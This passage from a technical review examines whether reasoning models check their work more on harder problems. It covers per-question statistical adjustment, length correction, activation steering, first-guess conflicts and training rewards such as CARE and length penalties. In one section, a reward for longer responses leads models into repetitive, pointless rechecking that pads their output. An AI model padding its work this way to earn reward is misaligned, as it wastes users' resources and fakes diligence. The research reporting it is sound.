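Here n is the number of problems, k is the number of attempts at each, B is the variance between problems and W is the variance between attempts at the same problem. Suppose reflection counts have B = 2,000 and W = 500. With 30 problems and one attempt at each, the standard error of the mean is 9.1 reflections. With 32 attempts at each, it falls only to 8.2. With 500 problems and one attempt at each, it is 2.2.

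In this example, 80% of the variance lies between problems. That share is realistic for at least one property of reasoning traces, a measure of internal activity studied in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026). If the share is similar for reflection, an AIME average still mainly describes those particular 30 problems, even with 32 attempts at each.

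A small benchmark can also have little effect on an average pooled with larger ones. AIME makes up 1.9% of the problems that Zhang and colleagues pooled, so their averages contain almost no information about it.

### Models whose traces are public

The results describe only models with readable traces, a limit that applies equally to the easy and the hard benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ partly because their full traces were available.

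The link between self-checking and accuracy also seems to depend on the model. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied ten models with readable traces, all open-weight except Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. Most of them answered mathematics questions correctly more often when they spent less of the trace on review, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern. Chen and colleagues found that steps in which the model monitors its own work were associated with correct answers in MiniMax-M2, but not in the older models.

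Many of the open-weight models are also closely related. The R1-Distill models were all trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so a pattern shared by four of them is weaker evidence than one shared by four unrelated models.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

Comparing only attempts at the same question removes differences between questions. Feng and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the six difficulty levels of HARP, a collection of problems from US mathematics competitions, and added the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model attempted every question 16 times. Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled each passage of the reasoning trace as progress or review, and the "review ratio" was the share of the trace's characters in review passages.

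They then subtracted each question's average from its attempts:

adjusted review ratio = attempt's review ratio − average for that question

If a question's attempts average 50% review, an attempt with 58% review scores +8, regardless of the question's difficulty. Correctness was adjusted in the same way, then correlated with the adjusted review scores. Questions that a model always or never solved dropped out of the analysis because they don't have both right and wrong attempts to compare.

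In most models, shorter traces and lower review ratios were associated with correct answers. This relation was most consistent at HARP levels 4 to 6. On easier questions the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with more review. The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted correctness better than either measure. Deleting an abandoned line from a wrong trace and letting DeepSeek-R1 continue from there raised its success rate from 20.9% to 29.4% when the line was the first one abandoned, and from 9.7% to 23.8% when it was the last.

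These results suggest that heavy reviewing is often a sign of an attempt that is going badly. They can't show whether difficulty causes reflection, because subtracting each question's average also removes any effect of the question's difficulty.

The method also failed with the Qwen models on HARP, where accuracy fell to zero when Feng and colleagues always selected the shortest attempt or the one with the lowest review ratio. They suspect that these models had trained on the questions, but a model that remembers an answer should be able to give it briefly. A technical fault, such as empty traces among the shortest attempts, might explain the result better.

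Differences between questions can also hide a relation between time and success. Wang found that people working on H-ARC spent almost the same time on right and wrong attempts overall. On the same puzzle, though, successful attempts took about 27% longer, perhaps because some people gave up early. Easy puzzles were both quicker and more often solved, which nearly cancelled out that difference in the overall comparison. But the reasoning models' wrong attempts on H-ARC were longer even on the same puzzle.

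*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also adjusts trace length within each question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions the model nearly always or hardly ever solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest when the trace was about as long as the average correct attempt, or slightly shorter. This is another reason to be careful with benchmark averages, since the relationship between length and accuracy can depend on how hard the question is for the model.

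### Removing the effect of length

Gjølbye and colleagues show how completely length can distort a comparison between easy and hard problems. A model's activations at successive tokens form a path through a space with thousands of dimensions, and the researchers measured how direct that path was:

directness = straight-line distance from start to end ÷ total length of the path

A straight path has a directness of 1, and longer paths score lower almost automatically. For example, a path made of random steps of equal size has a directness of about 1 ÷ √n, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000. Harder problems have longer traces, so their paths would seem less direct even if the model worked in the same way.

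The researchers compared six reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training, on 500 programming problems from the website Codeforces, 500 MATH problems and 500 logic puzzles. They estimated difficulty from the results of 32 models, using a formula that gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a model's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The difficulty estimates agreed only moderately with outside labels, with rank correlations of 0.55 for Codeforces ratings and 0.42 for MATH levels.

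To remove the effect of length, they predicted each problem's directness from the logarithm of its trace length and kept the difference between the actual and predicted values. On Codeforces, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73 before this correction and +0.41 after it. Reasoning on harder problems seemed to wander more in the raw data, but after the correction it seemed more direct than expected for its length.

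The effect was much weaker on MATH, where the corrected median was +0.05. The median was +0.26 on the logic puzzles, but it was almost the same for models without reasoning training. The size of the effect also depended on the correction method. Two other methods ranked the models quite differently, although the gap between reasoning models and the others on Codeforces remained.

Directness doesn't measure reflection, but the study also used three small language models to label individual sentences in the Codeforces traces. Their labels agreed fairly well (κ = 0.72). In all four R1-Distill models, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt helped explain the link between difficulty and directness, after correcting for length. This suggests that these kinds of reflection vary with difficulty by more than length explains. Verification showed no such link in those models but a strong one in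 Phi-4-Reasoning, so the pattern may depend on how a model learnt to reason.

The same correction would work for reflection counts. If a model typically makes 30 reflections in a 10,000-token trace, a trace of that length with 36 reflections scores +6. The researcher can then test whether these differences rise with difficulty. The result should hold under several reasonable corrections, since the choice of formula clearly affected the results for directness.

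### Difficulty levels within one dataset

Comparing difficulty levels within MATH avoids several differences between benchmarks, because its problems have the same format and scoring and come from similar sources. Chen and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and found that at higher levels, a larger share of steps proposed hypotheses or reorganised earlier information, and a smaller share recalled similar problems. Longer traces showed the same trends. Because level and length rise together, separate correlations with each don't show which one matters.

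None of these three kinds of step is reflection, although a new hypothesis on a hard problem may well follow a failed one. Chen and colleagues report that reflective steps made up 23.3% of the steps in right traces and 22.1% in wrong ones, which is not a significant difference. A larger proportion of wrong attempts therefore probably wouldn't change DeepSeek-R1's reflection density much, though it would raise the number of reflective steps.

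*TRACES* (2026) measures checking more directly, by counting the steps that verify a result or state a conclusion at each MATH level. It separates right answers from wrong ones, and steps before the model first reaches the correct answer from steps after. On harder problems, more of these steps seemed to come before the correct answer. Because right and wrong answers are counted separately, a change in the mix of the two can't explain the increase. But harder problems also take longer to solve, so the higher counts may come from length.

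MATH difficulty levels are relative to each subject, so a comparison of level 1 with level 5 should compare problems from the same subject. Splitting MATH500 this way leaves few problems in each group.

### A comparison that would isolate difficulty

A better experiment would change the difficulty of a problem while leaving the rest of it alone. Researchers could write 300 new mathematics problems with numerical answers and no answer options, then prepare four versions of each:

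| | Short calculation | Long calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Hint gives the right approach | Easy | Longer but not much harder to work out |
| No hint | Approach harder to find | Both |

The hint makes a problem easier without changing its subject or format, while larger numbers or more cases lengthen the calculation without requiring a new idea. If a model reflects more on longer calculations even with the hint, length is at least part of the reason. If it reflects more without the hint when the calculation is the same, the difficulty of finding an approach is probably responsible. Puzzles of adjustable size can't separate these two effects on their own, because a larger puzzle usually changes both.

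Each model would attempt every version 16 times, for 19,200 traces in total. Half of the attempts would be for estimating the pass rate and the other half for counting reflections, so that an unlucky run of attempts couldn't affect both. The prompt and sampling settings would stay the same throughout, with a token limit high enough that almost no traces reach it. People would check the detector on a sample of traces from each of the four groups, without knowing which version each trace came from.

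The analysis could then estimate the effect of removing the hint:

log(expected reflections) = a + b × (no hint) + c × (long calculation) + d × (wrong answer) + log(tokens)

Each of the first three variables is 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise, and a has a separate value for each problem. If b is 0.18, the model makes about 20% more reflections per token without the hint, because e^0.18 is about 1.2. Leaving out log(tokens) makes b measure the effect on the total number of reflections instead. Rechecks and rethinks need separate estimates, since removing a hint would naturally make the model change its approach more often but not necessarily check finished results more often.

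Including a term for wrong answers introduces its own, smaller bias. A model that succeeds without the hint may have found the approach quickly by luck, so its right answers could contain unusually little reflection. Researchers should therefore report the estimate with and without that term.

To measure familiarity, researchers could add a set of well-known published problems, each paired with a reworded version that uses different numbers. If a model reflects less on the originals than on the new versions at the same pass rate, familiarity affects reflection separately from difficulty. The whole experiment should include models that didn't learn from the same teacher, and any closed models whose developers will share full traces.

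## What makes a model check more on one problem than on another?

A model may check more on one problem than on another because it estimates that the problem is harder, because its first guess conflicts with the result it works out, or because of what its training rewarded. These causes can act together. Researchers have tested each cause by changing a model and comparing its reasoning traces, but most measured trace length rather than the number of checks.

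### An estimate of difficulty before the first word

A probe can estimate a problem's difficulty from a model's activations before the model has written anything. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) tested this on 60 open-weight models. The difficulty scores came from human test-takers' results for 500 AMC problems and from language models' success rates for 500 GSM8K problems. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores but only 0.58 with the model-based ones.

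The two sets contain different problems, and GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, which could lower the correlation by itself. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using the same AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty. Probes still predicted human difficulty better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own pass rate (0.40 to 0.64). For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation with the pass rate fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.40 at the high one. Some of that fall may be noise, because these pass rates were estimated from only five attempts per problem and vary little when a model solves most problems.

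Much of the estimate may come from the wording of the question. A simple statistical model given only the words reached 0.74 for human difficulty on the same problems. The estimate is also present in models without reasoning training. Lugoloobi and Russell's probes did about as well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.838) as on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (0.842), the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it. If reasoning training matters here, it is probably because it changes how the model uses the estimate.

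A model could hold an estimate of a problem's difficulty without using it. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, 2025) predicted the number of reasoning tokens from the activations at the marker that opens the reasoning trace. On MATH problems, the predictions correlated above 0.8 with the actual lengths in several R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) reports that trace length is also predictable from the prompt in models that take images. But hard problems need longer solutions, so any signal of difficulty will predict length, whether or not the model plans it.

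Sheng and colleagues therefore changed the activations themselves, a technique called steering. They computed a direction for each MATH level from 2 to 5:

direction = mean activations on problems of that level − mean activations on level 1 problems

The four directions were nearly identical, and their size grew with the level. Adding a small multiple of the average direction made the models reason for longer, while subtracting it made them reason less and usually solve fewer problems. The answer written after the trace stayed about the same length. Steering seems to work by changing how likely the model is to write the marker that ends its reasoning. Making that marker less likely could well lead to more checking, since a model that has an answer but keeps reasoning has little left to do except go over it.

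Another steering experiment is less clear. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which isn't a reasoning model, using the direction their probe had learnt. Steering towards "easier" made its responses shorter and more accurate. Steering towards "harder" made them longer and mostly less accurate, but some of the extra length may be repetition rather than more reasoning. In one example, the model repeated a fragment of a word until it ran out of tokens. Sheng and colleagues took their direction from groups of problems that also differed in trace length, so their result may reflect length more than difficulty.

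None of these experiments counted checks. The closest one, in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026), steered a 7-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K towards "deep" or "quick" thinking. At 371 places where the model had written "Hmm", steering towards deep thinking made reflective words more likely, and steering towards quick thinking made them less likely. The steering direction separates these two styles of thinking, not hard problems from easy ones, so it is still an inference that estimated difficulty affects how much a model checks.

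The 2026 study by Lugoloobi and colleagues suggests that the estimate could lead to unnecessary work. At every reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b wrote more on problems that people find hard, including those it could solve reliably. They conclude that reasoning length follows human difficulty more than the model's own chance of failure. However, problems that are hard for people may have longer solutions, and the study didn't compare problems with solutions of equal length.

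### A first guess that conflicts with the working

When DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", it worked out the correct answer, 3, and then kept rechecking it. *The First Impression Problem* attributes this to a quick guess that the model makes when it reads the question. The researchers found this guess by making the model answer each question 64 times without reasoning first, and for "strawberry" the guess was 2.

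They then split the questions in each set into two halves by how far the guesses were from the answer the model reached after reasoning. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Task | First guess correct | Correct after reasoning | Tokens, closer guesses | Tokens, more distant guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters (prompts in Chinese) | 55.8% | 99.2% | 557 | 736 |
| KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic) | 29.4% | 54.0% | 2,966 | 4,214 |
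| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 7,935 | 9,764 |

Across DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, traces were 21% to 43% longer when the guess was further from the correct answer, and reflective words were more common. The text before the first answer was about the same length however far off the guess was, which the researchers take as a sign that the questions were equally complex. The AIME comparison is weak because each half has only 15 problems, and because a large answer can be further from a guess than a small one regardless of difficulty.

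Two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B tested whether the guess causes the extra text. In the first, the researchers deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it reached an answer, and measured how much less it wrote from that point. For AIME 2024:

reduction = (10,796 − 7,706) ÷ (10,796 − 5,023) = 53.5%

The average length is 10,796 with the question and 7,706 without it, and the first answer appears at position 5,023 on average. On the other four sets, the reduction was 31% to 36%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting. It rose by one problem on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025, largely because fewer responses got stuck repeating themselves.

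Deleting the question also prevents the model from checking that it read the question correctly, so shorter traces alone don't show that the guess affects trace length. The stronger evidence is that the deletion narrowed the difference in trace length between close and distant guesses. Traces with distant guesses had been 43.1% longer on AIME 2024 and 31.5% longer on letter counting. After the deletion, they were 12.5% and 15.2% longer.

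In the second experiment, the researchers changed the model's guess for each letter-counting question by training it on 50 rewordings of a statement giving an answer. When the model's guesses had been close before training, training on false statements about the question made its responses 28% longer than training on false statements about other questions (455 tokens against 356). When the guesses had been far off, training on true statements about the question made responses 31% shorter than training on true statements about other questions (412 against 601). The second result is ambiguous because a model that has learnt the answer may need less working to reach it. The first is better evidence for the conflict, though it covers one simple task and measures the whole response, not only the checks.

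If a conflicting guess causes a model to check, checking could seem to follow difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's guess was right for over half of the letter-counting questions but almost never for AIME, so conflicts would be more common on AIME even if the model had no estimate of difficulty. A guess is also more likely to be right on a familiar problem, which may partly explain why familiarity shortens traces. But the models still reflected a little when their guess was close to the answer, so some checking has another cause.

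### What a reward for the answer leaves out

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't discourage needless checking, and it can even favour checks that achieve almost nothing. Suppose a check takes 300 tokens and corrects a fifth of wrong answers. It would raise the model's success rate from 98% to 98.4% on an easy question and from 50% to 60% on a harder one, increasing the expected reward in both cases. *The First Impression Problem* also suggests that such rewards may encourage repeated checking.

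A penalty for length changes the calculation. *To Think or Not to Think* tested this one on three sizes of Qwen3:

reward = correct (1 or 0) − response length ÷ maximum length

The maximum was 6,144 tokens, so the 300-token check incurs a penalty of 300 ÷ 6,144 = 0.049. The check is worth making on the second question, where it adds 0.10 to the expected reward, but not on the first, where it adds 0.004. In theory, applying the same penalty to every question is enough to make checking vary with difficulty.

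In practice, the penalty was unreliable. The 8-billion-parameter model learnt to write less and stayed accurate. The 4-billion model wrote less at first, but then its wrong responses grew longer again. The 1.7-billion model's responses shortened sharply after about 35 training steps, and its accuracy dropped.

The researchers also tried the opposite, a bonus for longer responses. Responses grew towards the length limit, and by late training only about 35% to 40% of those from the smallest and largest models contained a final answer. Phrases typical of repetitive rechecking also became more common. In one trace, the model calculates that a 19-by-11-foot room has a perimeter of 60 feet, writes "Wait" and calculates 60 again. A reward can therefore produce a lot of apparent checking that is unrelated to the problem's difficulty.

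### Checking before reinforcement learning

Models can correct errors before any reinforcement learning. Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, which has 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. They used other language models to create plausible reasoning that led to a wrong answer, mostly by inserting errors into correct solutions. They added "Wait," at the end and let OLMo-2 continue. A second test used OLMo-2's own wrong answers. The middle columns show how many of the 40 versions corrected at least one error:

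| Task | Inserted errors | Own errors | Correlation of open reflection with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench Hard | 40 | 35 | 0.77 |
| CruxEval, finding a program's input | 31 | 21 | 0.67 |
| CruxEval, finding a program's output | 40 | 22 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 28 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (a cleaned-up GSM8K) | 40 | 26 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 40 | 22 | 0.49 |

The last column shows the correlation between the logarithm of the computing power used in training and the share of responses to inserted errors in which the model openly acknowledges a mistake. This share rose with training on every task, most steadily in mathematics and least steadily on factual questions. On TriviaQA, much of the improvement came from correct answers that never mentioned the error, as one would expect if the model simply knew the fact.

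A threshold of one correction is very low, since the GSM8K test alone contained 9,070 altered solutions. Shah and colleagues also counted any right answer as reflection, even if the model ignored the error. Their classifier for explicit reflection was rarely wrong when it flagged a response, but it missed 24% to 39% of the cases that people had marked.

They also compared "Wait," with no prompt at all and with "Wait, I made a mistake". The accuracy after "Wait," closely followed a weighted average:

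accuracy = r × A + (1 − r) × B

Here r is the share of responses that openly reflect, A is the accuracy when a response includes an acknowledgment of a mistake, and B is the share of the other responses that silently reach the right answer with no prompt. If r is 40%, A is 60% and B is 10%, accuracy is 30%. On this account, "Wait," helps because it makes the model acknowledge an error more often.

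These results fit Liu and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-V3-Base already reflected before reinforcement learning. But they don't show that such models check more on harder problems, because every solution in the experiment contained an error.

### Training effort to match difficulty

Some newer training methods aim to make reasoning length depend on the problem. *To Think or Not to Think* sorted questions by the model's pass rate over 64 attempts into easy (above 75%), partly solvable (between 25% and 75%) and hard (25% or less). Qwen3-4B still solved 38 of its 64 hard MATH500 questions at least once. Length affected accuracy mainly on partly solvable questions, so the researchers designed a method, CARE, that decides for each question whether to encourage longer or shorter responses.

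CARE samples 16 responses to a question and ranks them by length. If the shorter eight are more accurate than the longer eight, it subtracts each response's length in tokens, divided by 6,144, from that response's reward. If the longer eight are more accurate, it adds that amount, and if the halves are equally accurate, it leaves the rewards unchanged. For example, if six of the shorter eight are right but only three of the longer eight are, a correct response of 1,536 tokens receives a reward of 0.75 and one of 3,072 tokens receives 0.50.

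These are the accuracy and average length for Qwen3-4B before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, and after CARE:

| Benchmark | Before | Ordinary training | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 90.2%, 4,834 tokens | 91.5%, 2,962 | 92.4%, 2,618 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.5%, 12,968 | 48.9%, 9,335 | 52.9%, 8,455 |
| AIME 2026 | 50.8%, 12,693 | 52.6%, 8,657 | 55.6%, 7,817 |
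| HMMT 2026 | 23.3%, 13,816 | 26.0%, 10,113 | 28.6%, 8,736 |

HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. CARE shortened responses by 46% on MATH500 and by 35% to 38% on the three harder sets. The reduction on the harder sets would probably have been larger without the test's limit of 16,384 tokens per response, which many of the original model's responses must have reached.

Most of the shortening also occurred with ordinary training, which has no length penalty. This is probably because training cut responses off at 6,144 tokens, so a longer attempt could not earn the reward. CARE also applies no pressure on questions that the model always solves, because both halves are equally accurate. Its shorter responses to very easy questions must therefore come from what the model learnt on other questions or from the token limit.

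The paper doesn't report length for each difficulty group, but it does report accuracy. These are the MATH500 results after ordinary training and after CARE, with questions grouped by the original model's pass rate:

| Original pass rate | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 16.6% → 13.9% | 23.0% → 24.3% | 23.4% → 23.3% |
| 25–50% | 44.9% → 50.4% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 69.1% → 71.9% |
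| 50–75% | 70.2% → 70.2% | 77.3% → 83.9% | 84.0% → 84.4% |
| Over 75% | 97.4% → 96.8% | 98.7% → 98.6% | 98.8% → 99.0% |

The clearest gains are in the two middle groups. Results on easy questions barely changed, and there was no consistent gain on hard ones. This fits the idea that the amount of effort matters most when a model can solve a question but doesn't do so reliably.

The choice of training method also changed how steeply length rose with difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote 2.7 times as much on AIME 2025 as on MATH500. The ratio rose to 3.2 after ordinary training or CARE, and to 3.5 after ALP, which penalises length more on questions the model usually solves. The token limits affect these ratios too.

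Other methods train models more directly to vary length with difficulty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, trained an image-reasoning model by comparing pairs of its responses to the same question. If the model usually solved the question, training favoured the shorter of two correct responses. If it usually failed, training gave extra credit to a correct response that was longer than a wrong one. For medium questions, length didn't affect the reward. If a model trained this way writes more on hard questions, the reward is an obvious explanation.

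### Effort settings

Developers also let users choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has low, medium and high settings. In the 2026 study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, which took the most common of five answers, the model's average accuracy across MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 was 86.6% at low, 91.4% at medium and 92.0% at high. Output length was more strongly linked to difficulty for humans at higher settings, so a measurement at one setting may not apply to the others.

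A high setting can be wasteful on easy problems. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b at the high setting scored 94.4% at an estimated cost of $2.40, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 94.5% for $0.34. gpt-oss-20b writes far more than the GSM8K problems seem to need, though it may well write less on them than on AIME.

A model can still reflect when its thinking mode is switched off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model in this setting. On AIME, its responses averaged 1.9 reflective words before reinforcement learning and 12.4 to 13.6 afterwards. Steering the original model towards its thinking mode also raised the average to 12.4, but the steered model solved 29% of the problems, while the trained model solved 43%. Reflective words therefore account for only part of the improvement from training.

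The prompt can also change how much a model reflects, as Ge and colleagues found when they added "Let's think step by step". Researchers who compare models should therefore report the effort setting and the prompt, and use the same ones for easy and hard problems. If they can, they should also test versions of the model from before and after any training that rewards or penalises length. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a model has a steeper curve because it estimates difficulty better or because its developer decided how many tokens it should use on easy problems.
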